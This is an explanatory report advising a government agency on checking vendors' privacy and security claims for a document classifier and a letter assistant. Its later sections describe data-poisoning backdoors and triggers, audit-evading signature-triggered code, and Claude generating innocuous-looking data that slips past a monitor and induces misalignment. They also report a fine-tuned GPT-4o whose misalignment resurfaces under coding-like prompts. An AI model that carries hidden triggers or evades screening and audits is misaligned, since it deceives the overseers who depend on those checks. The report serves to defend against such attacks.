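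The agency's plan to retrain the classifier every few months makes this harder. If the vendor trains four versions a year, each with an epsilon of 1, an applicant whose documents stay in the training set for two years has them used in eight versions. Against an attacker who queries all eight, the guarantee weakens to a combined epsilon of 8. The vendor could instead use each person's documents in at most two versions, each with an epsilon of 0.5, which keeps the total at 1.

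The agency can now add the missing privacy claim to its tender. For every person in the training data, all versions of the classifier together must satisfy differential privacy with an epsilon of at most 1 and a delta of at most one in 100 million. The threat model can assume that the attacker has the weights of every version and knows every applicant's record except the one under attack. The claim needs no confidence level because it rests on a proof instead of a sample, but the proof assumes that the vendor's software does what the mathematics describes.

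### What can break the guarantee

NIST published its final guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. According to NIST, the revisions made the draft's wording more precise. The draft presents a guarantee as a pyramid in which each layer depends on those below it. Epsilon is at the top, with the unit of privacy beneath it. The middle covers whether the algorithms are correct and how noise affects accuracy and bias. Below that are the threat model, system security and access to the data. The bottom layer is the exposure that results from collecting the data at all.

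Near and Darais also list hazards. Besides a large epsilon and a badly chosen unit, several could affect the agency:

| Hazard | How it could arise at the agency |
|---|---|
| Comparing epsilons that come with different deltas | One guarantee can be reported as ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01, or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A bidder might quote only the lower epsilon. |
| Custom code | The vendor writes its own noise routine, which contains a bug. The classifier works normally, so nobody notices. |
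| Other releases of the same data | The vendor also supplies an earlier version that it trained on the same applicants without noise. |
| Bias against small groups | Only 40 applicants hold a certain refugee travel document. The noise hides what the model could have learned from them, and it wrongly flags more of their documents. |
| Weak security for stored data | Thieves copy the 200,000 scans from the vendor's servers, so they have no need to attack the model. |

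Because of the bias hazard, the average rejection rate for genuine documents could be below the 1% limit while the rate for the 40 refugees is much higher, so the agency should ask for results by document type. Near and Darais strongly recommend using well-tested libraries to avoid the custom-code hazard.

### What privacy cost one language model

*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, Google, 2025) describes a language model with one billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. When Google released it, it was the largest such model whose weights anyone could download. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

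That unit does not correspond to a person. Someone named in 50 articles could have data in 50 or more sequences. Repeated sequences also count as separate units, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Adding the per-sequence limits would give an epsilon of 14 for a short text that appeared in seven sequences.

The team compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with a version of OpenAI's GPT-2.

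| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The team concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The gap between the two Gemma models doesn't isolate the effect of private training, because VaultGemma also used the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2. But its lower trivia score makes sense, since a model that cannot depend much on any single document has difficulty learning facts that few documents mention.

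The team also tested memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches that differed by up to 10%. Earlier Gemma models reproduced some of their training text, and VaultGemma reproduced none. By the 3/n rule, zero matches in a million support a rate below about three per million for text sampled in the same way. The test would not detect a model that revealed a person's diagnosis in different words.

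These results don't predict how much accuracy the agency's classifier would lose. Classifying documents is a narrower task, but the agency has far less data. VaultGemma averaged its noise over batches of about 518,000 sequences, while the agency's whole training set has 200,000 people. Smaller batches leave more noise in each update. The agency could ask the vendor to train the classifier without differential privacy and with it at several values of epsilon, and to report the share of forgeries each version catches. Each version the vendor releases weakens the privacy guarantee for applicants, so the vendor should not release the trial versions.

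### The dispute over large epsilons

Near and Darais report a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. There is less agreement about how much protection values between 1 and 20 give, though many organisations have used them. In some experiments, values near the top of that range did not provide meaningful privacy, but the effect depends heavily on the situation.

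The main argument for accepting a larger epsilon is that the privacy calculation usually assumes an extremely powerful attacker, who can see the model after every training step and knows every record except the one in question. The former husband sees only the classifier's answers. Noise and clipping also make it harder for a model to memorise individuals, even when the proven limit is too weak to matter. If an epsilon of 1 made the classifier useless and 8 did not, choosing 8 would still be better for applicants than training without noise.

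At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee doesn't rule out an attacker identifying nearly everyone in the training data. A vendor who argues that real attackers are too weak to do this is no longer relying on the proof. That argument is an empirical claim, and the vendor should support it with a privacy audit, an experiment that attacks the training process to measure how much it leaks.

The second argument is stronger for deciding what to write in a tender. The agency can give credit for private training at an epsilon of 8, but it should count it as a sensible precaution, not a guarantee. It also has to check whether each bid states epsilon per scan or per person before ranking them. For an applicant with four scans, an epsilon of 2 per scan gives no better limit than an epsilon of 8 per person.

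### The dispute over public data

Private training from scratch reduces accuracy so much that developers often train a model on public web data first and add differential privacy only for fine-tuning, the further training on private data. The letter assistant's vendor might fine-tune its model on past letters this way. The model would already have learned English from the web, so the noise would affect only what it learned from the letters.

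The VaultGemma Team objects that a model may already have memorised personal details in the first stage of training, and that private fine-tuning does not erase them. Anyone with the weights could try to extract those details. The team warns that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security, and cites a 2024 position paper by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini.

Data protection law also still applies to personal information published on the web. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The draft confirms that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when private organisations scrape personal data from public sites, and notes that people often don't know this is happening.

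Private fine-tuning still has value despite this objection. If the vendor does it correctly, with the applicant as the unit of privacy, the people who wrote the letters get the full guarantee for those letters. The agency should require the vendor to name the data the guarantee covers, because a label such as "differentially private assistant" would wrongly suggest that it also covers people whose details came from the web.

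### When the vendor offers no guarantee

Most bidders may have no differential privacy to offer, and the agency then has to rely on weaker evidence. It can start by asking whether the vendor needs the personal data. If an assistant trained without real letters handles the post nearly as well, there is little reason to train it on them. If real letters do help, the vendor can replace names, telephone numbers and reference numbers with invented ones before training. The EDPB's scraping guidelines recommend similar steps, including precise criteria for what to collect, filters, and synthetic data. Replacing names is not enough to make a letter anonymous, because an unusual illness in a small town can identify someone.

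The vendor should also remove duplicates. A letter that appears five times in the data affects the weights five times as often during training, so the model is more likely to memorise it. Exact copies are easy to find, but the agency's files may also contain the same letter scanned twice, or a complaint that an applicant sent again with a new date. The vendor should search for these near copies too, and report how many it removed.

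For the assistant, the agency can request the same kind of memorisation test that the VaultGemma Team ran, using the letters from the fine-tuning set. Because an average over all letters could hide a few serious leaks, testers should concentrate on the letters with the most sensitive or unusual content. They should also record partial leaks, such as a correct diagnosis with the wrong date. For the classifier, the agency can request a membership inference test that reports the detection rate at 0.1% false alarms, and compare the result with the table above. An attack that finds 10% of the training set at that rate would be a bad result, even if its average accuracy was barely better than guessing.

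Limits on outputs make attacks harder. The agency could show applicants whether staff will review a document, but not the classifier's confidence score. It could also limit how often anyone can submit the same document. These measures don't change the model's weights, so they offer no protection if the vendor shares the model with other customers or someone steals it.

### When European regulators consider a model anonymous

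The GDPR does not apply to a model itself if the model is anonymous, so vendors have a reason to claim that theirs is. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that every trained model is automatically anonymous. Regulators have to decide case by case. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of someone obtaining that data through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant for every person in the training data.

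Regulators must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that only employees can reach may therefore need less testing than one that anyone can download. The EDPB's opinion lists evidence to examine, including how the developer chose and reduced its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and which attacks it tested. No item on the list is conclusive. The opinion also states that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

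In July 2026 the board went further in a draft that updates its predecessor's 2014 advice, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data can safely count as anonymous if it passes three tests:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of attributes that relates to one person.
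- No Linkage: nobody can match the data to other information about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual that general knowledge would not support.

Failing one test does not settle the matter, but it requires further analysis.

One way to apply the No Inference test is to compare what someone can infer from a result produced with a person's records and from one produced without them. Differential privacy limits the difference between the two for every person. That fits the EDPB's requirement better than an average memorisation rate, because identifying a single individual can be enough to make the data personal.

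The agency's former husband is a realistic threat under the draft, which includes partners, friends and neighbours among the people who might identify someone and cautions against assuming that nobody has a motive. The draft also recognises that an attack may be too unreliable to count. In one example, an attacker infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff but gets only one right and cannot tell which. The blackmailer is in a similar position at an epsilon of 1, when at most about three of his twelve accusations are correct. At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee alone would not rule out a reliable attack.

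The legal test for anonymity is an "insignificant" likelihood, which does not correspond directly to a value of epsilon. A vendor that claims its classifier is anonymous therefore has to explain why its epsilon, unit and δ meet that test for the people likely to attack the model. Even if the classifier is anonymous, the scans remain personal data for as long as the vendor keeps them. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it can find that the responsible organisation has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

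## Checking a privacy claim

A differential privacy guarantee holds only if the vendor's software implements the mathematics correctly. A mistake such as setting the noise for the wrong clipping limit would not show in the classifier's ordinary behaviour, but a privacy audit can reveal it.

### From guesses to a lower bound

The basic audit tracks one planted record through many training runs.

1. An auditor makes a *canary*, a record that a model is likely to memorise, such as a blank image or a genuine passport labelled as forged.
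2. She tosses a coin to decide whether to add the canary to the training set. The vendor's software then trains a model in the usual way.
3. A colleague who hasn't seen the coin examines the model and guesses whether the canary was in the training set. He usually guesses that it was if the model's error on it is low.
4. They repeat this many times with fresh noise. The detection rate is the share of models trained with the canary that he identifies. The false alarm rate is the share of the other models that he wrongly picks out.

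Differential privacy caps the detection rate at e^ε times the false alarm rate, plus δ. Rearranging this gives a lower bound on epsilon:

ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false alarm rate)

Suppose the vendor's software trains 2,000 classifiers, half of them with the canary. The colleague identifies 230 of the 1,000 that had it and wrongly flags 3 of the 1,000 that did not. The raw rates give ln(0.23/0.003), or 4.3, but some of that could be luck. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a safer calculation, which replaces each rate with the less favourable end of its confidence interval. At 95% confidence, the detection rate is at least 20% and the false alarm rate at most 1%, so epsilon is at least ln 20, or about 3.

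That result refutes a vendor's claim of an epsilon of 2, which would allow a detection rate of at most 7.4% at a 1% false alarm rate. It is consistent with a claim of 8 but doesn't confirm it, because the true value could be 3, 8 or 30.

This audit could not have refuted a vendor's claim that epsilon is 8. Liu and Xiong (2025) calculate in *UniAud* that 1,000 trials can show an epsilon of at most about 5.6, even if every guess is right. Using 10,000 trials would raise that limit only to about 7.9, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of trials.

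Some published audits report inflated lower bounds on privacy loss. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that many auditors choose the guessing rule on the same models they use to measure its error rates, so they can pick whichever rule happened to do best. When Modi and colleagues chose the rule on one set of models and measured it on another, the bounds were often 3 to 10 times weaker. An agency that relied on the inflated bound might reject an honest vendor.

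### Auditing in one training run

Few vendors would train 2,000 classifiers for an audit. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to get a valid bound from a single run. The auditor tosses a separate coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data, then guesses only the results she is surest about. Leaving δ aside, if the claimed epsilon holds, she can expect to be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73% at an epsilon of 1 and 88% at an epsilon of 2. Getting 90 of 100 guesses right would be strong evidence against an epsilon of 1, because the chance of doing so well would be less than 1 in 10,000. At an epsilon of 2, the chance would be about one in three.

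This bound is loose for private training because it allows every guess to be as accurate as epsilon permits. With bell-curve noise, only the few surest guesses can come close to that accuracy. Xiang and colleagues calculate how accurate the surest guesses should be, given how many canaries the auditor chose them from. Their bounds nearly match the theory for simple noise-adding programs, and on private training they beat those from the earlier one-run methods the researchers tested.

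*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers and found that audits of private training that used a single run had detected an epsilon of about 4.5 at best when the true value was 8, even if the auditor could see every intermediate model. Such an audit would not have caught a vendor who claimed an epsilon of 5 when the true value was 8.

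A year later, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, got closer by giving each canary a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no guess. At every training step, their auditor measures how far the noisy update points in the direction of the canary's gradient, and the score is the sum of these measurements. The scores of canaries left out of training contain only noise and form a bell curve centred on zero. The scores of included canaries form a second bell curve, shifted by √T × q × C, where T is the number of steps, q is the chance that a step uses a given record, and C is the clipping limit. The auditor calculates epsilon from the two curves, allowing for sampling error.

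Agrawal and colleagues trained an image classifier with 5,000 canaries, which lowered accuracy by about 1%, and then introduced three errors modelled on documented failures. In each case the vendor would have claimed an epsilon of 8, so an audit catches the error only if its bound exceeds 8. Agrawal and colleagues compared their method with the 2023 method and a later one by Mahloujifar and colleagues.

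| Error | True epsilon | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as the accounting assumed | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Each record used twice as often as the accounting assumed | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The new method detected all three errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues' method missed the doubled steps, and the 2023 method detected none of them. The new method could still miss smaller errors. It recovered 83% of the true epsilon in the error-free run, and at that rate the audit would contradict a claim of 8 only if the true value exceeded about 9.6. The method also requires access to every noisy update and assumes that the scores follow bell curves, which they did closely in these experiments.

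Outside auditors can often see only a model's answers, and one-run audits are usually much looser in that case. Liu and Xiong designed canaries that influence one another less, and report that with answers alone their audits matched those that used thousands of runs.

The bell curves also show how much a single epsilon leaves out. With 2,500 steps, a q of 8.2% and the noise level that Agrawal and colleagues give, which corresponds to an epsilon of roughly 8, the two curves are only about 1.6 standard deviations apart. An attacker using these scores at a false alarm rate of 0.1% would detect about 6% of the canaries, whereas an epsilon of 8 on its own allows a detection rate of up to 99.97%. Annamalai and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of detection rates against false alarm rates. A bidder who can't get epsilon below 8 could use that curve to make a stronger case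 that still rests on a proof instead of on the weakness of real attackers.

### Does the theory overstate the leak?

Vendors who defend a large epsilon can argue that real attackers see much less than privacy accounting assumes, so the true leak is smaller. Modi and colleagues examined this argument in August 2026. They note that earlier audits of standard private training came within about 30% of the theoretical epsilon, so the theory didn't overstate the leak by much in those tests. The audits covered several kinds of attacker, including some who could dictate a canary's gradient and others who could only plant an image and inspect the final model.

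The evidence is weaker for the second kind of attacker. Annamalai and colleagues consider audits in that setting still far from tight. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the audit that came closest used worst-case starting weights, which no ordinary vendor would choose. When Modi and colleagues planted single images in training runs with a stated epsilon of 10, six audits gave bounds on epsilon between 0.5 and 3.5. Either such attackers learn much less than the theory allows, or the audits fail to detect some of what they learn.

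Modi and colleagues built a variant of private training that lowers these figures further. At regular intervals, it drops the records with the largest gradients in each category, up to about 10% of the training set in total. They prove that this filter leaves the stated epsilon unchanged, because it scores each record using only that record and the privately trained model. The audited epsilon often fell to about zero against attackers who plant images. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points or less in all but one of 25 comparisons.

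Attackers who control gradients broke the filter by planting two groups of canaries whose effects cancelled out. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, and the audited figure for the whole group rose from 4.4 to 27.3. This doesn't contradict the guarantee of 10, which covers one record and not hundreds, but it shows why a low audit result can't replace the proof. The filter might also drop unusual records first, such as those of the agency's 40 applicants with a rare refugee travel document. Modi and colleagues found only a mild effect on minority groups, provided the groups were large enough or the filter dropped few records.

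### How a dishonest vendor can pass

The cases so far involve honest mistakes, but a vendor may also cheat. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that no black-box audit can then verify any differential privacy guarantee. In a black-box audit, the auditor submits datasets and inspects the models the vendor returns.

The proof uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The vendor's training program looks for a valid signature in a particular part of the dataset. If it finds none, it trains privately, as promised. If it finds one, it runs a different program that has no privacy protection and can reveal the data. An auditor without the key can't produce a signature, so she never triggers the second program, however many datasets she tries. The same trick works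 in a finished classifier that the vendor hosts. A scan with a signature hidden in its pixels could make the software return the applicants' records.

The theorem assumes only that nobody can forge digital signatures. Black-box audits can still refute a claim and catch careless errors, but a pass means little if the vendor has a reason to cheat. An auditor who can read the training code has a better chance of finding the trigger.

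Bell and colleagues propose checking the training with cryptographic proofs that keep the data and the model secret. For ordinary private training, this means checking nearly every step. An earlier system took about 100 hours for a simple model on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Bell and colleagues' alternative works for convex models, whose error is lowest wherever its slope is zero.

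Training proceeds in phases. In each phase, the vendor minimizes the loss on part of the data, with a penalty for moving far from the previous phase's weights, and then adds noise. Minimizing the loss can take many steps, but the verifier can check the result by computing one gradient per record and confirming that the total gradient, including the penalty, is close to zero. The verifier also checks that the vendor drew the noise correctly. On data the size of MNIST, verification took about three hours on a laptop.

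The method computes fewer gradients than training does, but it takes longer because cryptography greatly slows every calculation. The training took less than 20 seconds on a graphics processor. At the speed Bell and colleagues measured for records with 1,024 features, checking one record for each of the agency's 200,000 applicants would take about 12 hours.

The vendor could use the method if it took an image network trained on other data and trained only the last layer on applicants' scans. Nobody has yet compared the method's accuracy in detail with that of standard private training. Bell and colleagues' software lets only the participating verifier check the result, although their design allows anyone to check it.

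### Testing a model that has no guarantee

If a vendor does not use differential privacy, the agency would request a membership inference test, which compares records from the training set with records from outside it. The result depends heavily on how the outside records are chosen. If the testers compare last year's training scans with this year's applications, an attack might detect a new passport design instead of membership, and its error rates would then be a poor measure of privacy. The vendor should instead set aside a random sample of applicants before training and use their scans as the outside records.

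The sample of people held back from training has to be large. With 1,000 people, a measured false alarm rate of 0.1% is one false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as 0.56%. With 10,000 people, the same measured rate is ten false alarms, which would put the true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

False alarms also make it hard to prove that a model was trained on one person's data. Suppose the former wife wants to show that the vendor trained the classifier on her identity card. The model's error on her card is low, but it might be just as low for any clean scan of a common card. The low error is only weak evidence unless someone measures how often the test would wrongly pick her out, which requires training models without her card. An audit gets such models by choosing at random which records to include in training.

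Hiding the classifier's confidence scores gives less protection than it may seem. Modi and colleagues repeated an attack on HAMP, a defence that trains models to be less confident and scrambles their scores but has no formal guarantee. The attack ignores the scores and submits 18 flipped or shifted versions of an image, noting which ones the model labels correctly. After learning from 64 models what memorised images look like, it detected 28.5% of deliberately mislabelled images at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. That corresponds to an epsilon of at least 5.6 by the audit formula, without allowing for sampling error. Any limit on repeat submissions should therefore also cover altered versions of a document.

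A null result, where the attack does no better than guessing, may mean that the model leaks very little or that the attack is too weak. The testers may also have averaged over ordinary records while the model memorised a few unusual ones, or run too few trials. Modi and colleagues calculate that an attack with 11 detections and one false alarm, out of equal numbers of trials, has a raw epsilon of 2.4, but the lower bound falls to zero after allowing for sampling error. A report with only the words "no leakage detected" could conceal such a result.

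The agency can use a positive control, such as the assistant's undefended copy, to check whether the attack was too weak. For the classifier, the vendor could train a version on which it expects the attack to succeed, for example by adding no noise and repeating mislabelled scans many times.

### What the agency should ask the vendor for

The request should begin with the privacy unit, which for the agency is one applicant with all their scans. The vendor should also state whether it compares training sets by adding or removing one person, or by replacing one. Replacing a person is one removal and one addition, so the same program typically has an epsilon about twice as large under the replacement definition.

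The vendor should also provide its code, the clipping limit, the noise level, the sampling rate, the number of steps, δ, and the name and version of the accounting software, so that the agency's own expert can recalculate epsilon. All three errors in Agrawal and colleagues' table were mismatches between the numbers used in the accounting and those used in training. Someone with the code and the training logs could find them by comparing the two, without running an attack.

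The code also shows how the software forms its batches. Modi and colleagues report that developers commonly shuffle the data into fixed batches but calculate epsilon as if the software had drawn each record at random. The standard proof does not cover shuffled batches. The agency should accept an epsilon only if the calculation matches the batching method in the code.

Auditors should be able to see the noisy update at every step and plant canaries. Liu and Xiong distinguish auditing the training program, which can use artificial data, from auditing one particular model. The agency can therefore have the program audited on invented documents before the vendor trains on any applicant's scans, and again whenever the vendor changes the code.

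The audit report should state the guarantee, the unit, the sampling method, the attacker's access and the confidence level. Annamalai and colleagues suggest putting these on a one-page "Auditing Card". The agency should also ask for the largest epsilon the audit could have detected. If that is below the epsilon the vendor claims, the audit could not have refuted the claim.

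## Evidence about training data and bought-in components

An agency looking for poisoned training data doesn't know what an attacker planted, or whether he planted anything, whereas a privacy auditor knows what to look for because she plants her own canaries. The worst outcome of poisoning is a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. For the fraud ring that files honest applications with marked identity cards, the trigger would be the small mark in the corner of the card.

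### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

Suppose the ring has succeeded, so the classifier accepts every forgery that has the mark and still catches 97% of the others. The agency tests it on 1,000 unmarked forgeries, and it misses about 30. The agency's rule allows 38, so the classifier passes. A test ten times larger would give the same result, because the flaw has no effect on documents without the mark.

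The vendor may not know about the backdoor either, since few vendors train a model entirely from their own data. Suppose this vendor started with an image network that another company had trained on public photographs, and fine-tuned it on the 200,000 applicants' records. The assistant probably runs on a language model that a third company trained on text from the web. Someone could have introduced a backdoor at any of these stages.

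### How few poisoned examples are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of every size they tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made attacks on large models look impractical, because even 0.1% of a vast collection is a lot of text to plant.

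The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. They also behaved normally when given a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester who nearly guessed it would still have missed the attack.

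Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers do before release. The fixed number also doesn't hold for every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attack in which the percentage mattered, with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. But a model's size alone offers little protection. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* covers 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights and reports that the larger ones were more susceptible.

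The agency therefore shouldn't accept a vendor's assurance that any poisoned data would be too diluted to matter. It receives 250 documents in an eighth of a day. The 250-document figure comes from language models and may not hold for an image classifier, but an organised fraud ring could submit a few hundred applications.

### Training data that looks harmless

Vendors often screen training data with software that flags suspicious examples. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how well a determined opponent could evade such a screen. They told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would pursue harmful aims its developers did not intend, and let Claude practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production.

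According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), the datasets had up to 5,000 examples. The screen rejected any dataset with more than 10% of its examples flagged, or more than 100 in total, so a full-sized dataset could have at most 2% flagged. After enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed with very few flags and caused broader misalignment than datasets known from the research literature. Most of it was fiction and role-play. Each example looked harmless, and the harmful pattern appeared only across thousands of them.

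The test favoured the attacker. Claude had full access to the monitor and did not have to imitate real training data, so the agency can't infer from the result how often an outsider would succeed. Screening is also only one of Anthropic's defences. But the test shows that data can be harmful even when screening finds nothing wrong. Removing the visibly bad parts may not be enough either. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough (2026)*, researchers deleted the harmful actions from training data for AI agents, and models trained on the rest still became misaligned. The researchers could not establish which feature of the remaining data was responsible.

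A more cautious vendor might train a trial model on a suspect batch and look for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that this can fail too. In one experiment, they took a small network that reads handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. Each poisoned image had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. They then put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had never poisoned, and the network read only 9.8% of these as 7. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the extra data alone did not cause the rise. Without the patch, the network misread at most 0.3% of the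 test images as 7.

Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model, which had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request in the set included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists, it answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

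They explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so training cannot separate their effects and mostly links the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task break that link, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 to show the shape of the effect, so the agency can't use the formula to predict a risk. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones.

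The experiments used small models and artificial poison, but the agency's retraining similarly mixes a few marked identity cards with many unmarked ones. The vendor should therefore test the model trained on the complete mixture, because a trial on one quarter's new documents could miss a backdoor.

### Listing the components and checking the files

The agency should first request a list of every dataset, pretrained model and piece of software behind the system, with its source, version and date. The list can expose a component that nobody has examined, or data from a source that anyone can edit. If researchers later find poisoned data in a public dataset, the agency can also use the list to check within minutes whether its classifier depends on the affected version.

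The list can't show that a source was clean on the recorded date. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which is often used as training data. An accurate entry for a Wikipedia download would not reveal such edits.

The next check uses a file hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from every byte of a file, so changing a single weight changes the hash. If the vendor's copy of a model has the same hash that the supplier published, nobody has altered the file since the supplier computed the hash. The check doesn't detect earlier tampering, such as poisoning during training. It also fails if the vendor takes the hash from the same website as the file, since an intruder could replace both.

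### Testing and scanning the model that arrives

The agency should then re-run the vendor's evaluations on the model it receives. This catches a corrupted file, the wrong version or a general loss of accuracy, and it can catch open misbehaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested an audit by a person working with an automated agent. The audit identified three models that the team had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. But the team had not trained the sabotaging models to conceal their behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about whether such an audit would find a backdoor.

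Scanning looks for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Software can search for one small patch that makes the classifier accept many different forgeries. A hit doesn't prove poisoning, because the stamp-like patches that Pintore and colleagues put on invoices worked on models that nobody had poisoned. The agency would want the vendor to fix the weakness either way. A search for small patches can miss other kinds of trigger, such as a slight tint across the whole card. The vendor can provide a positive control by planting a backdoor in a copy of the classifier and checking whether the scan finds it.

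Another kind of scan compares a fine-tuned language model with the model it started from. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtracted one model's internal calculations from the other's and found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves traces that reveal the subject. If the assistant's vendor says it fine-tuned the model only on benefit letters, traces of something else would need an explanation. The scan requires the weights of both models, and it cannot find a backdoor that was already in the original, because both models contain it.

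### Retraining on known data

If the agency doubts a bought-in model, it can ask the vendor to fine-tune it on data of known origin. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened their backdoors. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and they compared only three mixtures, so nobody can yet say how much clean training is enough.

Further training can also hide a problem from the tests. *Conditional misalignment (2026)* describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became broadly misaligned after researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code. After they trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, its rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions fell to 0.1%, but it still gave substantially misaligned answers to two of them when the prompt resembled its earlier coding data. Evaluations should therefore include inputs that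 resemble each dataset on the component list.

Clarke and colleagues put clean and poisoned examples in the same training run, whereas the vendor would add clean data afterwards, so their result doesn't mean that clean fine-tuning makes an existing backdoor worse. Training a new model from scratch would avoid any backdoor in the bought-in network, but 200,000 applicants' records may be too few to train an accurate classifier, and some of them could be poisoned too.

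### A majority vote with a guarantee

A vendor can prove a limit on the effect of poisoning in its own dataset. *Deep Partition Aggregation (2020)* introduced the method, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks (2023)* explains it clearly. A fixed rule assigns each training document to one of k groups. The vendor trains one model on each group, and the models vote on every new document. A poisoned document goes into only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

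Moving a vote from the winning answer to the runner-up cuts the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer cannot change as long as the number of added documents is less than

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

Suppose the vendor trains 201 models, and 151 of them label a document forged while 50 label it genuine. The lead is 101, so an attacker who added 50 poisoned documents could not have changed the result. Altering an existing document counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The certified accuracy for a given number of poisoned documents is the share of test documents that the vote labels correctly and whose labels that many poisoned documents could not have changed.

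More groups mean more tolerance but less training data for each model, and therefore lower accuracy. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning (2022)* relates the tolerance to N/n, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of clean examples one model needs. If its conjecture is right, no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For the agency's 200,000 records, counting one document per applicant, the trade-off looks like this:

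| Models voting | Documents per model | Most poisoned documents tolerated, even if every model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | about 9,500 | 10 |
| 201 | about 1,000 | 100 |
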